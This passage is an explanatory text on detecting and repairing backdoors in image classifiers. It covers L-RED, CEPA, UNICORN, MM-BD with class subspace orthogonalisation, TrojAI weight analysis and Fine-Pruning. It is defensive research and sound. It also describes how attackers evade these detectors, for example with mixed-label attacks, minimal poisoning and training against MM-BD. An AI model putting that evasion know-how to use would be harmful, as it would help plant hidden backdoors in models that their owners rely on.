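The pairwise search uses images from only one class at a time, so it needs a fair number from each class. With too few, a small change may happen to work on all the images of a healthy pair. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) returns to one search per target class, using images from all the other classes together, but determines during the search which of those classes matter.

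For a candidate target class, let *q*ₛ be the share of images from class *s* that the current change moves into it. L-RED looks for the smallest change for which the weighted average *Q* = Σ *w*ₛ*q*ₛ reaches 0.9. The weights *w*ₛ add up to 1 and start out equal. After each step, the search sets each weight in proportion to

exp(*q*ₛ/*τ*), where *τ* = −log *Q*

Early on, *Q* is small and *τ* is large, so the weights stay nearly equal. A class whose *q*ₛ is 0.5 higher than another's gets only 1.2 times the weight at *Q* = 0.1, but about nine times the weight at *Q* = 0.8. The search thus concentrates on the likely source classes only when there is reasonable evidence for them. Committing to one class at the start could leave the search stuck with a healthy pair.

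The outlier test is a simpler version of the earlier one. It uses one value of *r* per class, fits the gamma curve to all but the largest, and uses *K* as the exponent in the p-value formula.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested the method on 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, with one, three or nine source classes, and on ten clean ones. All the triggers were small additive changes.

| Method | Clean images per class | Attacks caught | False alarms |
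|---|---|---|---|
| L-RED | 8 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| L-RED | 2 | 56 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| L-RED with weights kept equal | 8 | 37 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| Pairwise search | 8 | 29 of 60 | 3 of 10 |

The version with equal weights caught all 20 attacks that had nine source classes but only 17 of the other 40, so the weights account for the improvement. Ten clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, because one alarm in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. The only reason for an owner with eight or ten images per class to use just two is to save time.

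L-RED is faster because it needs fewer images. With eight images per class, it took 482 to 636 seconds on average, depending on the kind of attack, which is no faster than the pairwise search. With two, it took 129 to 169 seconds. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and therefore 9,900 pairs, L-RED used one image per class and finished in under three hours, whereas the pairwise search takes several days.

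Xiang, Miller and Kesidis suggest running a detector for invisible triggers alongside one for visible patches. This covers more attacks, but a model without a backdoor could be wrongly flagged by either detector. Yang and colleagues have since tried to make such detectors more sensitive by adding class subspace orthogonalisation, which reduces the influence of a class's ordinary features during the search for a trigger.

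### Two classes, or several targets

All these tests compare classes with one another, so they need enough clean classes to establish what is normal. A model with two classes, such as one that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", has too few. Suppose its mask norms are 5 and 500. The median is 252.5 and both norms are 247.5 away from it, so the MAD is also 247.5. Both classes score 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different norms give the same score, so the test can never detect a backdoor in a two-class model. The pairwise search doesn't work either, because it sets aside the larger of its two values and has only one left to fit a curve to.

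Having several target classes causes a similar problem. If five of ten classes have backdoors, the norms might be 62, 58, 65, 60, 55, 12, 13, 11, 14 and 12. The median is 34.5, the scaled deviation is 34.1, and the smallest norm scores only 0.7. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection on the German signs became very difficult with more than eight target classes out of 43. For handwritten digits the limit was three out of ten. The searches still worked, and on the German signs every target class had a smaller mask than any healthy class. A cautious owner can therefore look at the reconstructed triggers directly even when the outlier test finds nothing, as Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest.

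*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) replaces the comparison between classes with a statistic called expected transferability. The method takes two random clean images from the same class. For each image, it finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify that image, then tests the change on the other one. In a model without a backdoor, a change tailored to one image usually fails on another, but in a backdoored model, the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on both.

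Let *a* be the probability that both changes transfer to the other image and *b* the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases exactly one transfers, and since the two images are interchangeable, each is equally likely to be the one. The probability that the first image's change works on the second is therefore

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

Expected transferability is above 1/2 exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The detector can use 1/2 as its threshold for every model, regardless of the number of other classes, healthy or not. The method performed well with this threshold on six image datasets, and it can use different search algorithms, including ones for additive changes and for patches. It also extends to models with more than two classes and several attacks. The pairwise test is not designed for several target classes because it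 sets aside only enough values for one. Expected transferability needs a separate search for each clean image, so the computation required grows with the number of images used.

A fixed threshold still depends on the search finding the right kind of change. If the trigger bends the image but the search only adds fixed pixel values, the changes it finds may not transfer, even in a backdoored model.

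### Triggers of a form the search does not assume

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier searches assume a static pattern in the pixels and so fail on triggers such as a change of artistic style. Even an ordinary patch is hard to reconstruct with an additive search, because turning a dark pixel yellow requires a different change from turning a bright pixel yellow.

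One solution is to search for the common change inside the network, where different pixel changes may produce the same response. Xiang and colleagues added the change to the output of the first convolutional layer, which picks out simple visual features. This search detected a patch that their additive search on pixels missed, and it raised no false alarms on the 25 clean models.

CEPA, the detector that Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this further. It gives each image *x* its own change *δ*ₓ in the pixels, but requires all these changes to have about the same effect on the activations of a chosen layer. Write *h*(*x*) for the activations of that layer and *μ* for the common effect. For source class *s* and target class *t*, CEPA minimises

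average over clean images from *s* of [ −log *p*ₜ(*x* + *δ*ₓ) + *λ*·‖*h*(*x* + *δ*ₓ) − *h*(*x*) − *μ*‖² ]

The first term moves each image towards class *t*, and the second penalises changes whose effects differ from *μ*. The search alternates between two steps. It first adjusts each *δ*ₓ slightly while keeping *μ* fixed, then updates *μ*. The second step needs no search, because the value that minimises a sum of squared distances is the mean:

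*μ* = average of [ *h*(*x* + *δ*ₓ) − *h*(*x*) ]

As in the pairwise search, the pixel changes start at zero, which helps keep them small. To detect an attack that works from every class other than the target, CEPA pools the images from those classes and runs one search per target.

In a healthy model, the changes should act like ordinary adversarial examples, each exploiting a different weakness, so their effects should be scattered. The effects should be similar in a backdoored model, and their common effect *μ* should be large because a trigger has to override the evidence for the true class. CEPA combines these two signs in the ratio *σ*/‖*μ*‖, where *σ* is the root-mean-square distance of the individual effects from *μ*. An unusually small ratio or an unusually large ‖*μ*‖ suggests a backdoor.

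Li and colleagues tested CEPA on five CIFAR-10 models, using ten images per class. Four of the models had backdoors, each with a different trigger, and one was clean. The table lists the MAD scores, and the usual threshold is again 2.

| Layer and statistic | Patch | Warping | Chessboard | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, size of *μ* | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
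| Layer 5, ratio | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, size of *μ* | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, ratio | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, CEPA detected all four triggers with both statistics, without being given the trigger type. At layer 13, it missed the chessboard trigger. Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and reporting a backdoor if any score is high enough. With a threshold of 2, this rule would have flagged the clean model, which scored 2.02 at layer 13, a result they call borderline. The experiment included only one clean model for this dataset, so it can't show how often the rule would raise false alarms.

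The choice of layer also mattered on CIFAR-100, where CEPA detected a patch at layer 5, with scores of 28.44 and 14.03, but missed it at layer 10. Li and colleagues explain that layers near the input do not yet represent the trigger suitably, while in layers near the output the model's score for the target class masks the trigger.

The common effect seems to capture the backdoor. When Li and colleagues took new images and looked for pixel changes that would reproduce *μ*, the model assigned between 81% and 93% of the altered images to the target class. In another test, an attacker who controlled training tried to hide the backdoor from CEPA. CEPA still detected it, the attack succeeded only 75% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell to 83%. This was a single attempt, so a better one might do more damage.

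### UNICORN's search for the trigger's form

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but apply them to a transformed version of the image:

altered image = *φ*⁻¹( (1 − *m*)·*φ*(*x*) + *m*·*v* )

Here *φ* converts the image into another representation and *φ*⁻¹ converts it back. For a patch, *φ* leaves the image unchanged, and the formula is the one Neural Cleanse uses. For a photo filter or a warp, the trigger may be a fixed pattern in a small area of some other representation. UNICORN searches for *φ*, the mask and the pattern together, using two neural networks to approximate *φ* and its inverse.

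With this much freedom, the search could find a transformation that simply turns the image into a member of the target class, so UNICORN restricts it. Converting an image and converting it back must almost restore the original, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must still look like the original. The search also picks out a small group of units that respond to the trigger, and the model must predict the target class even when all the other units have the activations of a different image. In tests on one network design, removing this last requirement lowered the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to about 65%.

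The next table compares UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 network, with ten clean images per class. It shows the share of new images that each reconstructed trigger made the network classify as the target class.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Photo filters, average of three | 68.34% | 96.20% |
| Warping | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Reduced colour precision | 55.83% | 99.33% |

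UNICORN averaged 95.60% across all the networks and attacks in the study. The *TrojAI Final Report* cites this figure in calling UNICORN a robust solution, but it measures how well the reconstructed triggers work on backdoored models. A detector also has to avoid finding a similarly effective change for healthy classes, and a more flexible search has more ways to find one.

Li and colleagues object to the amount of computation UNICORN requires. It needs two extra networks for each candidate target class, and an owner who wanted to cover attacks with a single source class might need two for each of the 90 source-target pairs in a ten-class model. Li and colleagues also argue that the owner must obtain or train these networks before the search, but Wang, Mei and colleagues trained them during the search, on the same clean images, using a server with six graphics cards.

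CEPA avoids the extra networks but is also slow. It took about two hours on one graphics card to test a CIFAR-10 model that had taken 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours to test a CIFAR-100 model with only two images per class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse and L-RED each took about 15 minutes or less. An owner can run those two first and try CEPA or UNICORN if neither finds a backdoor.

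## Detecting a backdoor without assuming what the trigger looks like

The searches in the previous section all assume something about the trigger, even if only that it has a similar effect inside the network on every image. MM-BD, by Wang and colleagues, measures how confident the model can become in each class, without searching for a trigger, and treats a class with unusually high confidence as a possible target. It needs no clean images and takes about half a minute on a CIFAR-10 model.

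### Why a trigger inflates the margin

A logit is the model's raw score for a class. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the model picks the class whose margin is positive.

The ordinary features of a class vary a lot. Birds, for example, come in many species, and the same bird looks different from different angles. A trigger, however, is much the same in every poisoned image, and it has to outweigh everything in the image that points to the true class. Wang and colleagues argue that a model therefore overfits to the trigger during training, raising the target class's logit and lowering the others far more than necessary.

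A linear model shows part of the reason. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, *g*_c(*x*) = *w*_c·*x*, and the trained model gives the label of every training image a margin of at least *τ*. Take a clean image *x* from source class *s*, and a poisoned copy *x* + *v* that the attacker has labelled as target class *t*. Then

*g*_s(*x*) − *g*_t(*x*) ≥ *τ*

*g*_t(*x* + *v*) − *g*_s(*x* + *v*) ≥ *τ*

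Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves

*g*_t(*v*) − *g*_s(*v*) ≥ 2*τ*

The trigger alone must favour the target class over the source class by at least 2*τ*, while an ordinary training image only needs a margin of *τ*. These are minimum values, so the argument doesn't rule out a class without a backdoor having a larger margin. The argument also assumes a linear model, which deep networks are not, so the evidence for MM-BD is mainly experimental.

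### The search and the p-value

For each class *c*, MM-BD computes the largest margin that any image can produce:

*r*_c = max over *x* of [ *g*_c(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *g*_k(*x*) ]

The search may use any image with valid pixel values. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the margin. Wang and colleagues repeat this from 30 starting points and keep the largest margin. The final image need not look like anything recognizable or contain the trigger, so the owner learns which class is suspicious but does not get a reconstructed trigger to use in repairing the classifier.

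The outlier test is the one from L-RED with a slightly different exponent. If *r*_max is the largest statistic and *H* is the gamma distribution fitted to the others, the p-value is

*p* = 1 − *H*(*r*_max)^(*K* − 1)

With ten classes and a threshold of 0.05, the test reports a backdoor if a single healthy class would exceed *r*_max less than 0.57% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compared MM-BD with older detectors on 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 30 clean ones. Half of the attacks used a single source class and half used all nine non-target classes. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class.

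| | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise search | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive triggers caught | 65.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Patch triggers caught | 89.2% | 19.2% | 91.7% |
| Blended triggers caught | 35.0% | 55.0% | 93.3% |
| False alarms on clean models | 43.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Clean images per class | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Average time | 308 s | 343 s | 27 s |

Each of the older methods did best on the triggers it was designed for, while MM-BD did about equally well on all three kinds. Its false-alarm rate was well above the 5% that the threshold is meant to give. On CIFAR-10, the test estimates what is normal from only nine values, so the fitted curve can easily be wrong. On CIFAR-100, with 99 values, MM-BD raised no false alarms on 30 clean models.

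The method also works on models that don't classify images. It correctly classified all 20 speech-command models, ten clean and ten backdoored. It did worse on models that recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds, where it detected seven of ten attacks and wrongly flagged two of ten clean models.

MM-BD can't test a model in which every class is a target unless the owner has a threshold from elsewhere. An attacker who controls training and knows about the detector can also evade it. In one test of this, the model had a p-value of 0.34, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time and clean accuracy was 88.75%. The attacker needed more than ten hours of extra computing for a model that normally takes 35 minutes to train. An attacker who can only add images to the training set can't use this method.

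### Distinctive classes and weak backdoors

Even without such an attacker, MM-BD can fail if an unattacked class has features so distinctive that the model becomes extremely confident in it. This can cause a false alarm on a clean model, or hide the attack in a backdoored model because the target class no longer stands out.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by training clean models with more pictures of trucks than of anything else. MM-BD still worked when the imbalance was moderate but raised false alarms when it was severe. Some traffic signs are much more common than others, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the resulting imbalance in the data explains their false alarms on the German signs.

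The backdoor may also be too weak to produce an outlier. In a test of clean-label attacks, MM-BD detected one model in ten when the trigger worked on 11% of images, six in ten when it worked on 65%, and all ten when it worked on 94%. These figures suggest that most of the backdoors it misses don't work very well.

Yang and colleagues tested MM-BD on attacks that used the smallest amount of poison that still gave an attack success rate of around 90%. With a chessboard trigger and one source class, MM-BD detected 32% of these attacks, compared with 87% in the original study. An attacker who uses little poison can therefore create a backdoor that works well and is hard to detect.

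### Class subspace orthogonalisation

Yang and colleagues observe that a target class can get a high score from its own ordinary features or from the trigger, while a healthy class has only its ordinary features. If the search for each class has to avoid that class's ordinary features, healthy classes should lose most of their score and the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger. They call this method class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO).

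The linear case makes the idea exact. In some linear classifiers, including support vector machines, the weight vector of a healthy class *k* is a sum of its training examples *y*_i, each multiplied by a number *γ*_i that is zero or positive:

*w*_k = Σ *γ*_i *y*_i

The target class also has a poisoned example *b* in its sum, with a positive weight *α*:

*w*_t = Σ *γ*_i *y*_i + *α b*

CSO scores each class by the highest value of *w*·*y* over inputs *y* that have length 1 and are at right angles to all the clean examples of that class. Without the right-angle condition, the score would be the length of the weight vector, so a healthy class with a long weight vector could score higher than the target class. With it, a healthy class scores zero, because *w*_k is a combination of its clean examples. The target class's score is the length of the part of *αb* that lies outside the space its clean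 examples span, which is positive as long as the poisoned example isn't itself a combination of clean ones.

Here is an example with two features. The clean examples of class A lie along (1, 0), and those of the target class T along (0, 1). The attacker takes an A example, (1, 0), adds the trigger (−2, 1), and labels the result, (−1, 1), as T. Suppose training gives

*w*_A = 5·(1, 0) = (5, 0)

*w*_T = 2·(0, 1) + 2·(−1, 1) = (−2, 4)

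This model behaves as the attacker wants. The clean A example scores 5 for A and −2 for T, and the clean T example scores 0 for A and 4 for T. With the trigger, the A example scores −5 for A and 6 for T.

| Class | Highest score, ordinary search | Highest score, with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| A (healthy) | 5.00 | 0 |
| T (target) | √(4 + 16) = 4.47 | 2 |

The ordinary search ranks the healthy class as more suspicious. CSO restricts the search for A to inputs along (0, 1), where *w*_A gives a score of 0. It restricts the search for T to inputs along (1, 0) in either direction, and (−1, 0) gives a score of 2.

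### From right angles to a penalty

A deep network has no such list of examples, so Yang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty. They work with the activations *h*(*x*) of the last convolutional layer. For each class, they first learn a mask *M*_t that picks out the class's ordinary features by assigning each activation a value between 0 and 1. The later layers should recognise clean images of the class from the activations the mask keeps, but not from those it removes.

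The penalty for a candidate image *z* measures how closely its activations resemble those features:

*C*_t(*z*) = average over clean images *x* of class *t* of max( 0, cos( *h*(*z*), *M*_t·*h*(*x*) ) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero ensures that the search isn't penalised for moving in the opposite direction. Without the maximum, detection on one patch attack fell from 96% to 70%.

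MM-BD with CSO then maximises

margin of class *t* at *z* − *λ*·*C*_t(*z*)

and passes the resulting margins to the same outlier test as before. The weight *λ* is 400 in the experiments, which roughly balances the two terms. A value of 100 was too low and cut detection of the same patch attack to 70%, but results changed little between 400 and 800. Other detectors can use the penalty too, and Yang and colleagues also added it to Neural Cleanse and to the pairwise search.

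The drawback is that MM-BD now needs a clean set. Ten images per class is enough, and five did nearly as well, but with one image per class, 30% of the tests on clean models gave false alarms. MM-BD still works when the set is flawed. When Yang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of it, detection of the patch attack fell only from 96% to 90%, and blurring the images made no difference.

### How much CSO helps

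Yang and colleagues trained ten models for each attack and ran each detector five times on every model. The table gives their average results for MM-BD, before CSO on the left of each arrow and with CSO on the right. The last two columns cover the same four triggers: a patch, a chessboard, a small change to one or a few pixels, and a blended patch. These attacks had one source class on CIFAR-10 and seven on the other datasets.

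| Dataset | False alarms | All-to-one attacks caught | Attacks with few source classes caught | Mixed-label attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14% → 4% | 72.0% → 84.5% | 54.5% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 77.0% |
| German signs | 24% → 14% | 64.0% → 82.5% | 53.0% → 92.0% | 39.0% → 65.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | 22% → 12% | 68.6% → 82.0% | 56.0% → 89.0% | 34.0% → 61.0% |

Yang and colleagues devised the mixed-label attack, which combines wrongly labelled and correctly labelled poison so that the trigger affects only the source classes the attacker chose. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, collateral damage fell from 54% to 25%, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The attack was harder for nearly every detector in the study to catch, and without CSO, MM-BD missed more than four in five of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

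CSO improved the other detectors less evenly. On all-to-one CIFAR-10 attacks, the average for Neural Cleanse rose from 55% to 69%, but it still raised false alarms in 30% of tests on clean models. On Tiny ImageNet, its false-alarm rate fell from 90% to 72%, still too high to be useful. The pairwise search caught 10% of the one-source patch attacks before CSO and 12% after, because suppressing ordinary features can't help a search for the wrong kind of change.

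Some triggers remained difficult to detect even for MM-BD with CSO. It caught 36% of the all-to-one attacks that reduce an image's colour precision, up from none without CSO. The method assumes that a trigger produces activations unlike the target class's ordinary features, but this trigger's activations differed only slightly. Images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.63 to the target class's features, compared with 0.73 for clean images of that class. For the patch trigger, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data instead of 1%, detection of the colour-precision attack rose to 88%.

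Detection also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, CSO raised detection from 42% to 78% for an ordinary patch, but only from 0% to 20% for a mixed-label patch. Against two attacks that disguise the backdoor inside the network, CSO raised detection from 4% to 60% and from 0% to 40%.

These results are the best of any detector in the study, and they come from the people who designed both the detector and the hardest attack. With only ten models per attack, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. The improvement on attacks with few source classes is much larger and appears on all three datasets.

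### Comparing the model with reference models

All the detectors so far define what is normal by comparing the classes of a single model. If the owner has other models for the same task, those can serve as direct examples of a clean model.

One approach is to train many small example models, some clean and some with simulated backdoors, and then train a second classifier to tell them apart. META, one of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, works this way. It caught 83% of the attacks with one kind of patch but only 8% of those that changed a single pixel, because its examples didn't include triggers of that sort. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 32 hours, but testing a model after that takes almost no time, so the preparation is more worthwhile for somebody with hundreds of similar models to check.

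A second approach uses only clean reference models. The owner computes a detection statistic for each of *N* reference models and for the suspect model, and then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of reference models with a statistic at least as large as the suspect's) / (*N* + 1)

This is a conformal test, so it doesn't assume that the statistics follow a gamma curve or any other particular distribution. If the suspect model is healthy and comparable to the reference models, *p* will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*N* + 1), so the owner needs at least 19 reference models to reach 0.05. Wang and colleagues report that training one CIFAR-10 model takes 35 minutes, so training 19 would take about 11 hours.

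CBD, which Xiang, Xiong and Li published in 2023, builds a certified detector on this idea. It measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on one class when random noise is added to clean images. CBD limits the false-alarm rate with high probability, and it guarantees detection if the trigger is small enough and keeps working when noise is added to the image. The detection guarantee may not cover a large patch or a fragile trigger, though CBD may still find the backdoor.

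The limit on false alarms depends on the reference models resembling a backdoor-free version of the suspect model. An owner with a few hundred images can only train reference models much weaker than the vendor's model, and wouldn't need the suspect model if they could train one as good.

### Reading the weights directly

IARPA's TrojAI programme gave its research teams reference models, so it shows what detectors can do when they have such models to work from. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several methods that look for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model on any input.

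The simplest test doesn't require reference models. A trigger has to push many different images into the target class, so the final layer tends to accumulate positive weights for that class. The owner can add up the final-layer weights for each class and check whether one sum is an outlier. The normal variation in these sums differs between datasets and network designs, so the test works better with a threshold set on reference models.

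Another method computes summary statistics for every layer, such as the mean, the extremes and various measures of size, and trains a classifier on these numbers. Linear weight analysis is more direct. It puts all of a model's weights into one long list *T* and fits a logistic regression,

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*W*·*T* + *b*)))

where *W* and *b* are learned from labelled reference models. A model has millions of weights and there may be only a few hundred reference models, so the method first selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

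This only works if the same position in the list means the same thing in every model. Units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and two models trained from different random starting points will have their units in different orders. Sorting the values within each block removes the original order. The next table shows how well linear weight analysis separated clean from backdoored models with and without sorting. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

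| Models | Starting point | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| German signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps when the models started from random weights. It hurts when they came from a shared pretrained model, because the units of such models already line up and their order contains useful information. This could matter to an owner whose classifier was fine-tuned from a known public model. Fine-tuning more copies of that model, with and without simulated backdoors, would take much less compute than training reference models from scratch. A detector trained on those copies might miss triggers unlike the simulated ones, as META did.

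### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task. The organisers produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. They split each round's models into a public training set, a hidden test set and, in most rounds, a further holdout set. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on government computers without internet access. The organisers used the holdout set to check whether a team had gradually tuned its detector to the hidden test models, which was possible because teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

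The image rounds were harder in some ways than most academic tests. A model could have up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the image or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter. The organisers also released fewer public training models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored model.

Linear weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers from September 2022. Summary statistics did equally well on one set of malware detectors but scored 0.72 on a later set. A round from February 2023 shows the limits of weight analysis more clearly. Its models were object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, and they varied in design and training data.

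| Method | What it examines | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weight analysis | Individual weights | 0.52 |
| Summary statistics | Weights, layer by layer | 0.75 |
| Misclassification patterns | Errors on images with candidate triggers | 0.76 |
| ODSCAN | Reconstructed triggers | 0.93 |

On an earlier object-detection round with two model designs and one dataset, linear weight analysis scored 0.96 and ODSCAN 0.95. Weight analysis seems to depend on reference models very similar to the suspect. It also gets harder as models grow, since a larger network can spread a backdoor over more weights. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models, although it takes much more computing. This is fairly good news for an owner without reference models, who can still use trigger reconstruction.

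### Detectors on unfamiliar models

The organisers also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. Most did worse than they had in their own round. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well there but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries for February 2021 also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December, so better transfer was possible. All three rounds involved the same kind of task, but moving a method from images to language took the teams a lot of further work.

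Many detectors scored better on the public training models than on hidden ones, so they had partly memorised their examples. They did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have distorted the results. An owner should still be careful with a published AUC, because it measures how a detector performs on models like those in the test, and a purchased classifier may be quite different.

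### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some were ordinary errors, where the detector had found a class the model often got wrong. Others were natural backdoors, weaknesses that work much like a planted trigger but arise from training nobody tampered with. Reese and colleagues write that models can often develop them by learning shortcuts. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

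How often natural backdoors occur appears to depend on the type of model. ODSCAN found patches that changed a clean object detector's answer more than half the time. Many of the triggers it reconstructed for real backdoors worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so it needed further checks to distinguish them from the patches found in clean models. Wang and colleagues think natural backdoors may also explain MM-BD's weaker results on point clouds, and they describe ruling them out in general as an open problem.

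An attacker who discovers a natural backdoor can exploit it just as well as a planted one, so both threaten the owner. The difference matters for deciding whom to blame.

### What a positive or negative result justifies

The meaning of a test result also depends on how common backdoors are among models like the one under test. Let *π* be the probability of a backdoor before the test, *s* the share of backdoored models that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

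P(backdoor, given an alarm) = *πs* / ( *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f* )

P(backdoor, given no alarm) = *π*(1 − *s*) / ( *π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) )

Across all their CIFAR-10 attacks, Wang and colleagues report that MM-BD flags 91.3% of backdoored models (*s*) and 11.3% of healthy ones (*f*) at the usual threshold. Suppose 1% of models on the market have backdoors. Among 10,000 models, MM-BD would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 1,119 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 7.5% of the flagged models would have backdoors.

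An owner with specific reasons for suspicion might start from 10% instead. The table uses that figure. Its detection rates come from CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues in the first row and by Yang and colleagues in the other two.

| Detector and type of attack | *s* | *f* | Backdoor probability after an alarm | Backdoor probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD, ordinary attacks | 91.3% | 11.3% | 47% | 1.1% |
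| MM-BD, mixed-label attacks | 18% | 14% | 13% | 9.6% |
| MM-BD with CSO, mixed-label attacks | 77% | 4% | 68% | 2.6% |

Both studies counted an alarm that named the wrong class as a miss, so the true probabilities after no alarm may be slightly lower.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate the model further before discarding it. The owner can run a second detector of a different kind, such as one that reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class, and check whether the reconstructed trigger works on clean images that weren't used to reconstruct it. Two alarms are stronger evidence than one, but they aren't independent, since a naturally distinctive class may set off both detectors.

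A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. When Wang and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.05 to 0.005, MM-BD still caught 82.3% of attacks and raised no false alarms. But they tested only 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

How much a negative result should reassure the owner depends on how reliably the detector catches the attack in question. Passing MM-BD lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 1% if the attack is an ordinary one, but only to 9.6% if it is a mixed-label attack. The owner doesn't know which attack to expect, and a dishonest vendor can choose one that the common detectors miss. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably escape every efficient test.

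## Removing a backdoor by pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

Because no test can rule out a backdoor, an owner who has to keep a suspect model may want to repair it even if no detector has found one. Most repair methods can be used in this case because they don't require knowing the trigger or the target class. Some prune the units that the backdoor seems to depend on. Others fine-tune the model on clean images, or make it unlearn the backdoor by training it to correctly classify images that imitate triggered ones. Many methods combine these approaches.

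Researchers can tune a repair by measuring the attack success rate, but the owner of a deployed classifier cannot measure it. A method that works only with the right settings is therefore harder to use than its published results suggest.

### Fine-Pruning on a layer of four units

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that some units in a backdoored model are almost silent on clean inputs and respond strongly to the trigger. Their method has four steps:

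1. Run the clean images through the model and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Switch off the quietest unit, then the next quietest, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit that the owner has set.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean images.

In this example, a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs has a layer of four units. The model multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop".

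| Unit | Clean stop sign | Clean speed limit | Clean average | Stop sign with trigger | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The clean stop sign scores −4 + 1 + 0.1 = −2.9 and the clean speed limit scores 2.1, so the model classifies both correctly. The stop sign with the trigger scores −4 + 1 + 5 = 2, so the model classifies it as a speed limit. Fine-Pruning removes D first, which doesn't change any of the scores. Removing C barely affects the clean signs, which now score −3 and 2, but the triggered stop sign drops to −3 and the model classifies it correctly. Removing B as well would lower the clean speed limit's score to −1 and the model would misclassify it, so the owner keeps B.

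Fine-tuning alone may not work, because the gradient for a unit's weight is proportional to the unit's activation. With the same numbers, a clean stop sign changes A's weight 40 times as much as C's. If C's activation were zero on all clean images, fine-tuning would not change its weight.

In three backdoored models, Liu and colleagues had to prune 68% to 82% of the units in the last convolutional layer before the backdoors stopped working. The table gives the attack success rate before and after repair.

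| Model | Before | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to defend against.

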